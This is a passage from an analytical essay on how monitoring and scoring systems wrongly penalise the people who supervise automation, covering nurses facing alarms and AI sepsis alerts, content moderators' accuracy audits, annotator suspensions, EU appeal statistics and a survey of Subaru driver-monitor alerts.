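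A larger follow-up at a children's hospital supports the idea that nurses use judgement. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the median response took 10.4 minutes. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses reached patients in 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. Response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the effect compounded. Bonafide and his colleagues suspected that long-term exposure to needless alarms might affect response times more than exposure in the previous two hours.

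Suppose a ward like the one in the first study gave nurses a strike for every alarm they left unanswered for more than ten minutes. If slow responses were spread evenly over all alarms, 99 strikes in 100 would be for alarms that needed no action. The share would probably be higher, since nurses seem to respond faster to the alarms that matter.

### Making a warning hard to refuse

In hospitals, the closest thing to a lockout is a *hard stop*, an alert that blocks an order outright. It blocks only that order, not access to the whole system, and it applies to everyone, whatever their record. Like a lockout, it can stop someone who was doing the job properly.

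Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomized trial of a slightly weaker version between August 2006 and February 2007. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The combination makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians in the comparison group got the hospitals' usual intervention from a pharmacist.

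The trial included 1,981 clinicians and produced 342 alerts. Strom's team counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and after 20 of 148 in the comparison group (13.5%).

The university's review board stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had delays in treatment they needed, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. Penn Medicine wrote that none of the four came to harm, but Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the alert "actually hurt people".

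At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the block, so the block stopped roughly 85 more. There were four known delays, or about one for every 21 additional orders stopped. That ratio is very uncertain with so few delays, and the trial didn't show how many of the 85 orders would have caused bleeding.

The trial's definition of a desired response has an error built into it, because it counted a dropped order as a success whether or not the patient needed the drug. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals were still receiving both drugs, and Strom said that this was sometimes warranted, for instance for people with HIV. The main result therefore measures how strongly an obstacle changes doctors' behaviour, and it would be the same even if some of the obstructed doctors had been right.

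The inconvenience was a mild penalty, but it was immediate and certain, and it worked far better than the usual practice. Baumann and Friehe's experiment pointed in the same direction, since the probability of punishment mattered and its size did not. In the trial, a mistaken block left the patient without a drug, whereas a driver who loses Autosteer by mistake can still drive home.

The review board had at first refused to approve the trial because the hard stop seemed so obviously better that denying it to anyone would be unethical. Most alerts do seem to help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing and singled out the Penn trial's delays as an exception. Penn afterwards went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. Unlike this kind of alert, a pharmacist can take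 a prescriber's good reason into account.

### Scanning rates and workarounds

In many hospitals, a nurse must scan the barcodes on a drug's package and the patient's wristband before giving the drug. The software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order. Although this software isn't AI, it creates a record under the nurse's name, as a driver monitor does for a driver. A manager can use these records to work out how often each nurse scans and set a target.

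In 2008, Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround in this process, with 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on their computer carts, and some carried around pre-scanned drugs for several patients. Both habits defeat the safeguard. If a nurse scans a copied barcode on the cart, the software confirms that the drug is right for the patient it belongs to, even if the nurse is standing next to someone else.

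Other departures from the procedure are meant to get patients their drugs on time when scanning isn't possible. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists drug packages and wristbands without a working barcode, unavailable devices and poor network connections among the obstacles. A nurse who reads the label and wristband by eye because the scanner is dead loses the electronic check, but withholding the drug until someone fixes the scanner could be worse.

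A scanning rate doesn't distinguish nurses who scan the barcode on each dose from nurses who scan copies, and it may rank the second group higher. Suppose a hospital expects nurses to scan 95% of doses, and 8% of the barcodes on one ward are torn or smudged. A nurse who scans every readable barcode gets 92% and fails. A colleague who keeps a sheet of fresh copies on the cart gets 100%. The careful nurse is penalized, and the easiest way for her to avoid a penalty next month is to use copies too.

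The remedy, as with a cabin camera that can't see the driver's eyes, is to treat a failed reading differently from a lapse. A hospital could do that if its scanners logged failed scans separately from skipped ones, and the log would also show where it needs new labels. Someone would still have to compare the log with what happened at the bedside, because scanning a copied barcode produces a perfect record.

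Researchers often count both kinds of workaround together. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, based on disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, recorded whether each drug administration involved any workaround, defined as an informal, temporary way of "handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". Scanning a copied wristband and working around a dead scanner both fit that definition, so high workaround rates can't show how many nurses deserve a reprimand.

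Nurses seem to feel the conflict themselves. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, write of an "inevitable tension" in using workarounds to be a good nurse. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, mentions a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. If blame leads people to report less, a hospital's recorded errors may fall while the real number stays the same.

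No study of barcode scanning appears to count how many nurses hospitals disciplined for low scanning rates, or how many of those nurses had working equipment.

### Software that looks for thieves

Some hospitals run software to detect *drug diversion*, the theft of medicines by staff. A mistaken accusation can end a nurse's career. Knight, May and colleagues (2022) write in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics* that older methods, such as monthly reports of unusual drug use, "often erroneously flag clinicians who are not diverting", but they give no rate. Knight and May work for Invistics, which sells a newer system that they tested in ten US hospitals.

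The system scores every movement of a drug for signs of theft. One sign is that a nurse recorded throwing away a leftover dose more than four hours after taking the drug from the cabinet. Another is that the amounts taken, given and discarded don't add up. An honest nurse on a very busy shift might leave the same signs as a thief.

On a sample of these transactions, the model had a specificity of 95.9%, meaning it wrongly flagged about 4% of the low-risk ones. The researchers had labelled the top 2% of transactions as high-risk by a rule of their own, so the 95.9% measures how well the model reproduced that rule. It doesn't show how often the model would flag someone who had stolen nothing.

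The main test used 27.9 million past transactions by about 20,800 clinicians, including 22 nurses whom the hospitals had already caught stealing. The software flagged all 22, on average 160 days before their hospitals began to suspect them. But if it flagged 2% of all transactions, it raised about 557,000 flags, an average of 27 per clinician. Most busy nurses would then have had at least one flag, whether or not they were stealing, so an early flag for every known thief would be weak evidence that the software detects theft. At one health system, the software first flagged one of the thieves 36 minutes into the first day of data. The thefts may already have been under way, or the software may flag anyone that quickly.

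Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specificity on real cases and that they want to reduce the number of alerts. They also write that hospitals need trained investigators to protect innocent staff. A flag leads to an audit of the records and then possibly to an interview, so any penalty is several steps away. The software cut audit time from 4–20 hours to 10–30 minutes. Hospitals could use the time saved to clear innocent nurses sooner or to open many more cases.

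Users of the system record whether each flag they investigated was accurate. The company and its customers could therefore probably publish something close to a real false-accusation rate, at least for those flags, without collecting more data.

### Nurses who disagree with an AI alert

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, saw an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Beebe said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that overriding the alert needed a physician's approval, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative. The Wall Street Journal reported her story in June 2023,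 and *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review summarizes it.

UC Davis disputed this account of its rules. It said that the protocol was a recommendation and that a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violated standards of care. This case is not a false strike, because nobody punished Beebe and the hospital says that nobody would have.

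Her behaviour still makes sense if she believed in the threat. Suppose a nurse is 95% sure that an alert is wrong. If she overrides it, she runs a 5% risk of being the person who ignored sepsis. If she follows it, the patient has an unnecessary blood test, for which nobody will blame her. It is in her interest to comply, however good her judgement. The threat can therefore change patients' care every day even if no nurse is ever disciplined, and a count of false strikes would not measure any of this effect.

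A nurse who acts on a needless sepsis alert may give a patient care they don't need, whereas a driver who answers a needless reminder usually loses only a second or two. Discipline may also undermine the reason for having a nurse check the alert. Clinicians warned in the same report that colleagues who face penalties for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. That would increase automation bias, which accountability reduced in Skitka's experiments with students. The effects probably differ because the students were accountable for being accurate, while a nurse who fears punishment only for overriding is accountable for disagreeing with the alert.

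A survey by the union National Nurses United suggests that other nurses have met similar restrictions. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Among those, 17% could override it, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About 160 nurses, or 16% of the sample, had therefore disagreed with an AI system and could not overrule it alone. The union campaigns on this issue, and these figures do not measure how often nurses were disciplined for overriding AI.

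Refusing to follow an alert can be the right decision. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described such a case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A sepsis alert led the charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with low blood pressure. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and prescribed a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without the fluid. If the physician had not overheard, the record might have shown only that Hart disobeyed a sepsis protocol.

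In the same article, Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to check each one. Kaiser said that its tools support clinicians' decisions and that it tests them rigorously. A false-alert rate of one half would be excellent by the standards of bedside alarms, but each check takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk.

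Kaiser also monitors nurses who advise patients by phone. Seven current and former nurses said that those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or have to discuss their performance with managers, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), which reprints an investigation by The Markup. Even if Kaiser times the calls accurately, call length is a flawed measure of how well a nurse handled a call, because complicated patients take longer.

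### Who answers for an override

A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would have protected health workers from retaliation both for overriding a decision-support system and for relying on it, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). It would also have stopped developers from avoiding liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the output.

Liz Ortega, the bill's sponsor, told Capitol Weekly that workers are in a "double bind", because they get the blame if they follow a faulty system and risk retaliation if they override it. The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker even when an override harmed a patient. Ortega replied that nurses and doctors would still have to follow the standard of care.

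Protecting every override would end false strikes for overriding, but it would also protect someone who dismissed a correct alert without looking at the patient. In the deterrence formula, it lowers the chance of punishing careful staff but raises the chance that careless staff escape punishment. Judging each override by what a competent nurse would have done at the time avoids that trade-off in principle. However, it again requires a reviewer, and in the studies above, reviewers' verdicts on the same kind of alert ranged from approving most overrides to rejecting most of them.

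Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which leaves professional judgement with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). Around the same time he signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, which Maxwell calls the first in the US (*Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). That ban would probably not have helped a nurse in Beebe's position, because she feared a human manager who trusted the alert.

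A proposed federal law, the *Right to Override Act*, would go further. The text from Senator Markey's office defines an adverse employment action broadly enough to include any change that leaves a health worker materially worse off. A poor performance review could therefore count, as could a suspension. This matters because much of the pressure nurses describe consists of criticism and meetings that never put a disciplinary strike on their record.

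## Audits, appeals and quality scores in content moderation

Companies that moderate social media routinely have auditors re-judge a sample of each moderator's decisions, which gives them an agreed answer that hospitals rarely have when judging a nurse's override. A moderator with a low accuracy score in these audits can lose a bonus or the job, so an auditor's mistake can do the same harm as a false strike.

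Both moderators and account holders can be penalized in content moderation, but only moderators who check what an automated filter has flagged or removed are supervising AI. Account holders receive strikes when the platform removes their posts, and these strikes add up and expire much as a Tesla driver's do. EU law requires large platforms to disclose how they handle account holders' complaints, but no employer appears to publish similar information about its moderators.

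### How a moderator gets a score

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes the basic method. The company audited a sample of reviewers' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors. Facebook wrote that, in theory, two people reviewing the same posts would always reach the same decision.

Newton (2019), in *The Trauma Floor*, described how this worked at Cognizant, a contractor that moderated for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. He interviewed a dozen current and former employees. The scoring went like this:

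1. A moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random.
2. A Cognizant quality worker, who earned a dollar an hour more than the moderator, judged them again. Facebook's own staff then checked some of those verdicts.
3. The moderator had to give the right reason as well as the right decision. Removing a post under the wrong rule counted as an error.
4. The moderator could appeal each error. Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a more senior colleague to approve the appeal first.
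5. A score below 95% put the moderator's job at risk. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial programme before firing anyone, but three former moderators said these often served as a pretext for getting rid of people. Some moderators took their appeals to Facebook, which did not always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired them.

The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and never stayed at 95% for long. At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, the target was 98%, and many moderators apparently could not meet it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

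### A good moderator who misses the target

Suppose a moderator is right 98% of the time and her auditor is right 97% of the time. They choose between two labels, "keep" and "remove", and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.9512

The auditor marks her wrong on 4.88% of decisions, so her average score is about 95%, although her real accuracy meets a 98% target. On 2.94% of decisions she was right and the auditor was wrong, so 60% of the errors on her record are the auditor's mistakes.

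A small sample adds luck. In an audit of 50 items, a 98% target allows only one error. The table compares her with a careless colleague who is right 90% of the time:

| Auditor is right | Careful moderator fails | Careless moderator fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 26.4% | 96.6% | 70.2 points |
| 97% of the time | 70.8% | 98.9% | 28.1 points |

The careful moderator fails about one audit in four through bad luck even with a perfect auditor, and seven in ten with the imperfect auditor. As with Radner's longer reviews, a bigger sample doesn't correct for the auditor's mistakes, and she would fail a 500-item audit more than 99% of the time. Lowering the target to 95% helps, but she would still fail 44% of the 50-item audits.

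The last column shows the incentive from the deterrence formula, (1 − a − b), as a percentage of the full penalty. An auditor who is wrong only 3% of the time reduces this incentive by more than half.

### How often auditors are wrong

An agreement score does not show whether the moderator or the auditor made the mistake. The Phoenix site's score was about 92% when Newton visited. If the auditors were always right, its moderators were wrong on 8% of posts. But if moderators and auditors were equally accurate and chose between two labels, 92% agreement would mean that each was right nearly 96% of the time, and half of the errors recorded against moderators would be the auditors' mistakes.

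The rules in Phoenix could also change within hours. During breaking news such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and later to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. They were following an earlier instruction that the current rule had replaced.

Outside large companies, disagreement can be much more common. *Venire* (2024), a paper on a tool for volunteer moderators, describes two studies in which Reddit moderators re-judged old comments. Their verdicts differed from the original outcomes in 28% and 26% of cases. Reddit communities often have looser rules than Facebook, so these rates probably overstate the disagreement a professional audit would find. But professional labels also depend on how many people review each item. *Measuring the Prevalence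 of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the majority verdict of three human reviewers differs measurably from a single review.

Meta has published an unusually clear example of how the labels treated as correct can change. Its estimate of the share of Instagram views that include nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The labels measured the platform, not individual moderators, but similar changes in an audit team would alter moderators' scores too.

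A company could check which rules its auditors disagree on before using their decisions to score moderators. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) uses a synthetic data set in which three reviewers answer the same questions about 1,528 products. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.65 for one question and only 0.09 for another. If real auditors disagreed that much about a rule, docking a moderator's pay over it would make little sense.

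Auditors and moderators can also make the same mistake, a possibility that the example with independent errors almost rules out. A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, his decision counted as correct. Shared errors make scores look better than the work is, so a high score can hide a failure to enforce the rules, even though low scores can also be unfair to moderators.

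### What a low score costs

Recent accounts from London and Nairobi describe penalties much like those in Phoenix. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London with support from their trade union. One of them, Julius, said scoring below 90% at least three times in a row put a worker on a performance improvement plan, which he considered a way of letting people go. Lower accuracy also meant lower pay. The workers' target had risen to 172 videos an hour, or one every 21 seconds.

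Requiring three low scores in a row protects moderators from bad luck, but not from a persistent error in the answer key. Suppose each score covers 50 items. The careful moderator from the example would score below 90% in about 3% of audits, and in all three audits about once in every 25,000 sets of three. If an outdated rule made her auditor wrong on 12% of her decisions, her chance of three low scores in a row would be about one in three.

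Julius also said that a colleague who did just 0.2% better might get a bonus that you did not. If he meant 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, the gap is far too small for an audit to measure. Two moderators who both score around 95% would each need about 95,000 audited decisions before such a gap stood out clearly from chance. At the rate Facebook audited people in Phoenix, that would take more than 30 years.

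Withheld bonuses can amount to as much as 70% of a moderator's total pay, according to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of a report by the NGO Equidem. Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). For someone who depends on these bonuses, one mistaken score could be a much harsher penalty than a week without Full Self-Driving.

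*Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ based on more than 35 expert interviews, found that low speed or accuracy could trigger warnings or removal. It also warned that workers may have no way to appeal where software has replaced a human manager. None of these sources reports how many low scores were wrong. Their evidence comes from people unhappy with the system and organisations that campaign for them, so it shows what the penalties are much better than how often they misfire.

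### When AI writes the answer key

AI may now label a post before a moderator sees it and judge the moderator afterwards. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that show moderators the relevant rule and explain a suggested verdict. It proposes that similar models check the moderators' written decisions for misunderstandings. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a system in which a language model labels sampled posts to measure how much banned content a platform carries. The company tests the model against reference answers from policy experts, and repeats the test as rules and content change. A company could also use such labels to score moderators cheaply.

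Scoring moderators against an AI model's labels would be a bad idea if the same model also suggested the verdicts. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. A moderator who approves every suggestion would score 100%, while one who makes up her own mind and is right 98% of the time would score 93%. She would miss a 95% target because she catches the AI's mistakes, which is what the company employs her to do.

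In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former worker called Vivian said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there. He said the system began flagging very ambiguous content, which lowered reviewers' ratings and bonuses. Neither account establishes that the software was wrong, but a fixed reference answer is least reliable when a post is ambiguous.

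Such posts will probably make up more of reviewers' work. Meta had already automated half of its content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) had reported that the company would rely less on contractors. Meta wants the remaining reviewers to focus on the most sensitive and difficult cases (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025).

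This change alone can lower scores. Suppose moderators and auditors are each right 99% of the time on easy posts and 90% on hard ones. They agree on 98% of the easy posts and 82% of the hard ones. If hard posts go from a tenth of the queue to half, the average score falls from 96% to 90%, even though nobody has become worse at the job. An employer that keeps the old target would then be penalizing people because the AI handles more of the easy posts.

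Better AI could also reduce reference errors by replacing less accurate auditors. Meta told the Guardian that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). In the same article, Meta employees said that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English. Even if Meta is right, the gain for moderators would be small. Cutting an auditor's 3% error rate by 13% would still leave the careful moderator wrongly marked down on about 2.6% of her decisions.

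### Annotators suspended by automated checks

Data annotators compare, correct or write answers for AI models, so many of them check AI output much as moderators do. On crowdwork platforms they are independent contractors, and the Dutch research group SOMO notes that they get paid for a task only if the client rates the work positively. A mistaken negative rating therefore costs them the payment, even if the platform takes no further action.

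Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, also suspends accounts. One worker in India spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers, roughly five hours a day, and expected $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed the worker alleging a policy breach, suspended the account and paid nothing, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about unpaid wages but did not address the specifics.

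An anonymous Glassdoor review, *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project*, describes a different fault. Outlier had flagged the reviewer for submitting AI-generated content, among other things. The reviewer suspected that this was because they had used Outlier's own AI suggestion tool, which was described in training as an essential part of the work. If so, Outlier flagged a worker for text that its own software had written, which is an attribution error rather than a reference error. Outlier said in its reply that a human had reviewed the case, but it would not share the evidence behind its decision.

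Nobody has verified this account, and an annotator who had pasted in a chatbot's answers might write the same review. Outlier could find out by checking whether the flagged text came from its own tool. A count of suspensions, appeals and reinstatements would be more useful than either story, but Outlier does not appear to publish one.

### Guessing what the auditor will say

A score based on agreement with auditors rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's decision. If a moderator thinks a post is allowed but expects the auditor to call it a violation, removing it is the safer choice. Some of this deference is desirable, because platforms want moderators to apply the written rules rather than their own taste. Miguel often applied rules that made no sense to him, as his job required. Deference does harm when a moderator reads the rule correctly but gives the wrong answer to match the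 auditor.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Newton's reporting shows only that moderators looked to each other for the expected verdict. During breaking news, they tried to agree on how to treat a graphic image and sometimes settled on the wrong answer. Managers also discouraged them from sending difficult questions to Facebook, so an unclear rule could stay unclear.

There is better evidence that people dispute their scores. In Phoenix, the quality worker initially decided what counted as an error, so moderators had good reason to appeal every one. The careful moderator in the example is marked down for about 2.4 errors per 50-item audit, 1.5 of them undeserved. If appeals corrected all the undeserved errors, her average score would rise from 95% to 98%. But appeals take time and cause stress. Julius told Gebrekidan that going back and forth over who was right wasted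 everyone's time.

Randy, a former quality worker, said that moderators had confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year to make him change a verdict, and that they had threatened to beat him up. He began bringing a gun to work. An auditor under such pressure may restore points that the moderator did not deserve, so a successful dispute does not prove that the auditor's original verdict was wrong.

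Distrust extended beyond individual verdicts to the accuracy score itself. Miguel said of his score, "This number is fake." Newton describes him as very good at his job, so this was not just the complaint of someone with a bad score. The Cognizant employees whom Newton interviewed with their boss present were more positive and said they felt safe and supported.

### When strikes on accounts expire

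Strikes last much longer on social media accounts than they do for Tesla drivers. In 2025, strikes lapsed after 90 days on YouTube and TikTok, and after a year on Facebook and Instagram. YouTube could close a channel that got three strikes within 90 days. Each YouTube strike expires on its own date, whereas a new strike in a Tesla restarts the countdown.

A YouTube channel that received one mistaken strike a year, at random, would collect three within 90 days only about once in 40 years. As with drivers, the danger is errors that cluster. A history channel could get three strikes in a few weeks if the software mistakes its war footage for extremist propaganda. A software fault can do the same to many accounts at once. Meta acknowledged that a bug more than doubled its false positives during a very brief period in late 2025.

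### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest a platform's decision with the platform itself and then before an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025:

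| | Complaints or disputes | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN, an online shop | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Independent bodies, all large platforms | 7,770 | 85.5% |

These complaints concern removed posts, suspended accounts, product listings and limits on who can see a post. Many of those decisions carry no strike, so the table does not show how many strikes platforms reversed.

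TikTok's 46.2% figure also can't be taken as the share of all its decisions that were mistakes, because people who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Global Dating Insights, a trade site, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the same half-year. The two figures could both be right if wrongly penalized users were about 35 times as likely to appeal as rightly penalized ones. That difference is large but not implausible, since most people who post obvious spam never appeal.

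The raw counts are harder to reconcile. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in those six months. For the previous six months, TikTok (2025) reports 27.8 million removals with an accuracy of 99.2%. If removals stayed at about that level, the reversals would amount to about a quarter of them, far more than a 2.4% error rate would produce. Most likely, the complaints cover many decisions that aren't included in the count of removals.

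Meta's estimates come closer to the share of penalties that were wrong, because they cover all removals and not just contested ones. About 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one in 12 was wrong. However, Meta judges correctness by its own reading of its rules, and a removal does not always bring a strike.

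The number of successful appeals can also undercount mistakes, because some people never complain and the second reviewer may repeat the first one's error. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. People who complain also risk a penalty, because EU law lets platforms suspend those who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. If its reviewers consistently misread a rule, people who correctly keep objecting could be penalized a second time.

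The 85.5% from independent bodies has a different problem. Many of these decisions go to the user by default because the platform never sent the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). A default win doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong. The European Commission reports a much lower rate for the first half of 2025, with such bodies overturning 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

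Appeals can nevertheless show a minimum error rate. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that a platform admits a mistake when it reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rules. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were for other reasons, such as goodwill or new evidence.

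Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. If the reviewers share the original system's misreading of a rule, they will reverse too few decisions, and the minimum will be too low to reveal the problem. A platform can also make its record look better by granting fewer appeals. The Digital Services Act makes this easier because it does not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that were not overturned, and then every appeal it refused would raise its reported accuracy.

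A moderation contractor could use the same method on its audits. Suppose auditors mark 8,000 decisions as errors in a year and moderators get 1,200 of those marks overturned on appeal. At least 15% of the marks were then undeserved, unless auditors reversed some for other reasons, such as being threatened. A contractor that lets moderators appeal probably has both numbers already.

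## Surveys and interviews with supervisors

Video can show where drivers were looking when an alert came, but not whether they thought they deserved the alert. A *perceived false positive* is an alert that the driver considers undeserved, whether or not the driver was paying attention. Whether a penalty is fair depends on whether the monitor actually made an error. But perceived errors may matter more for whether drivers trust a monitor or switch it off, because drivers act on their own view of events.

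### Alerts that Subaru owners thought were wrong

*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a September 2024 IIHS survey of 3,475 US owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, a camera system that watches the driver's eyes and head. When the system detects distraction, the car beeps three times and shows a message telling the driver to keep their eyes on the road. It imposes no strikes or lockouts, and drivers can turn it off. It also works when no driving automation is on, so many of these drivers were not supervising automation when an alert came.

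Of the 3,246 owners who used the system at least occasionally, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. The survey asked the 3,151 who had received alerts how often they had felt they were not distracted:

| Not distracted when alerted | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Every time | 12% |
| Most times | 31% |
| Sometimes | 37% |
| Rarely | 15% |
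| Never | 5% |

These are shares of drivers, not of alerts. If "most times" means 75% of alerts, "sometimes" 40% and "rarely" 10%, the average driver considered about half of their alerts mistaken.

Yet 84% of users agreed that the system could accurately detect when a driver was looking at the road. Since 43% felt that most or all of their alerts had come when they were not distracted, at least a quarter of users must have held both views. This makes sense if they accepted that the camera had seen them look away but objected to the rule that treated looking away as distraction.

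### Which of those alerts were really wrong

Drivers' descriptions of what they were doing support this explanation. The survey put the question to 2,974 drivers who had felt they were not distracted, and they could give several answers:

| What the driver was doing | Share of drivers | Was the alert wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 52% | Yes, if the driver was checking for traffic |
| Adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls | 37% | Usually not |
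| Looking at the instrument cluster | 24% | Sometimes |
| Laughing or talking with passengers | 14% | Only if the driver was watching the road |
| Scanning for traffic, a parking spot or an address | 7% | Often |
| Looking at scenery, birds or billboards | 6% | No |
| Eating or drinking | 6% | Only if the driver was watching the road |

The last column is a judgement based on what driving requires. Cox and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that most of these alerts were correct because any task that competes with driving is a distraction. They add that buyers need examples of what the system is designed to flag. They are right about the radio and navigation. The monitor is meant to catch a driver who spends several seconds choosing a song, even if that driver feels in control.

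Their argument is weaker for lane changes. Subaru silences distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so they infer that these drivers had not signalled. They cite field observations by Ponziani, who found that only half of drivers signal when changing lanes. But a driver who checks the next lane for a lorry without signalling is still paying attention. That driver should have signalled, but a strike for distraction would be false. Glances at the instrument cluster are ambiguous too, because drivers check their speed and read warnings there.

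The questionnaire listed the first four activities in the table as options, but drivers had to type in the other three. People tick a box more readily than they write an answer, so the 7% for scanning the surroundings is probably too low.

The alerts most likely to be measurement errors came from the 19% of alerted drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away from the road when an alert came. Of these 595 people, 31% said they had been shifting in their seat, 13% mentioned touching their face or head, and 9% mentioned glasses or sunglasses, all of which can hide the eyes from a camera. In a strike system, glasses would matter most, because they could cause false alerts on every trip. Drivers who wear them can at least turn DriverFocus off. Among 133 owners who had done so in their settings and explained why, 9% said it didn't work well with glasses, while 41% complained of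 too many alerts and 40% of annoyance.

Drowsiness alerts were much rarer. Of the 1,163 surveyed drivers who had received one, 81% said an alert had come at least once when they did not feel drowsy. This does not mean that 81% of alerts were false, because a driver with one mistaken alert and nine correct ones would also be counted. Only 12% had ever received one when about to fall asleep, but the mildest alert is supposed to come well before that point. Drowsy people may also misjudge how drowsy they are.

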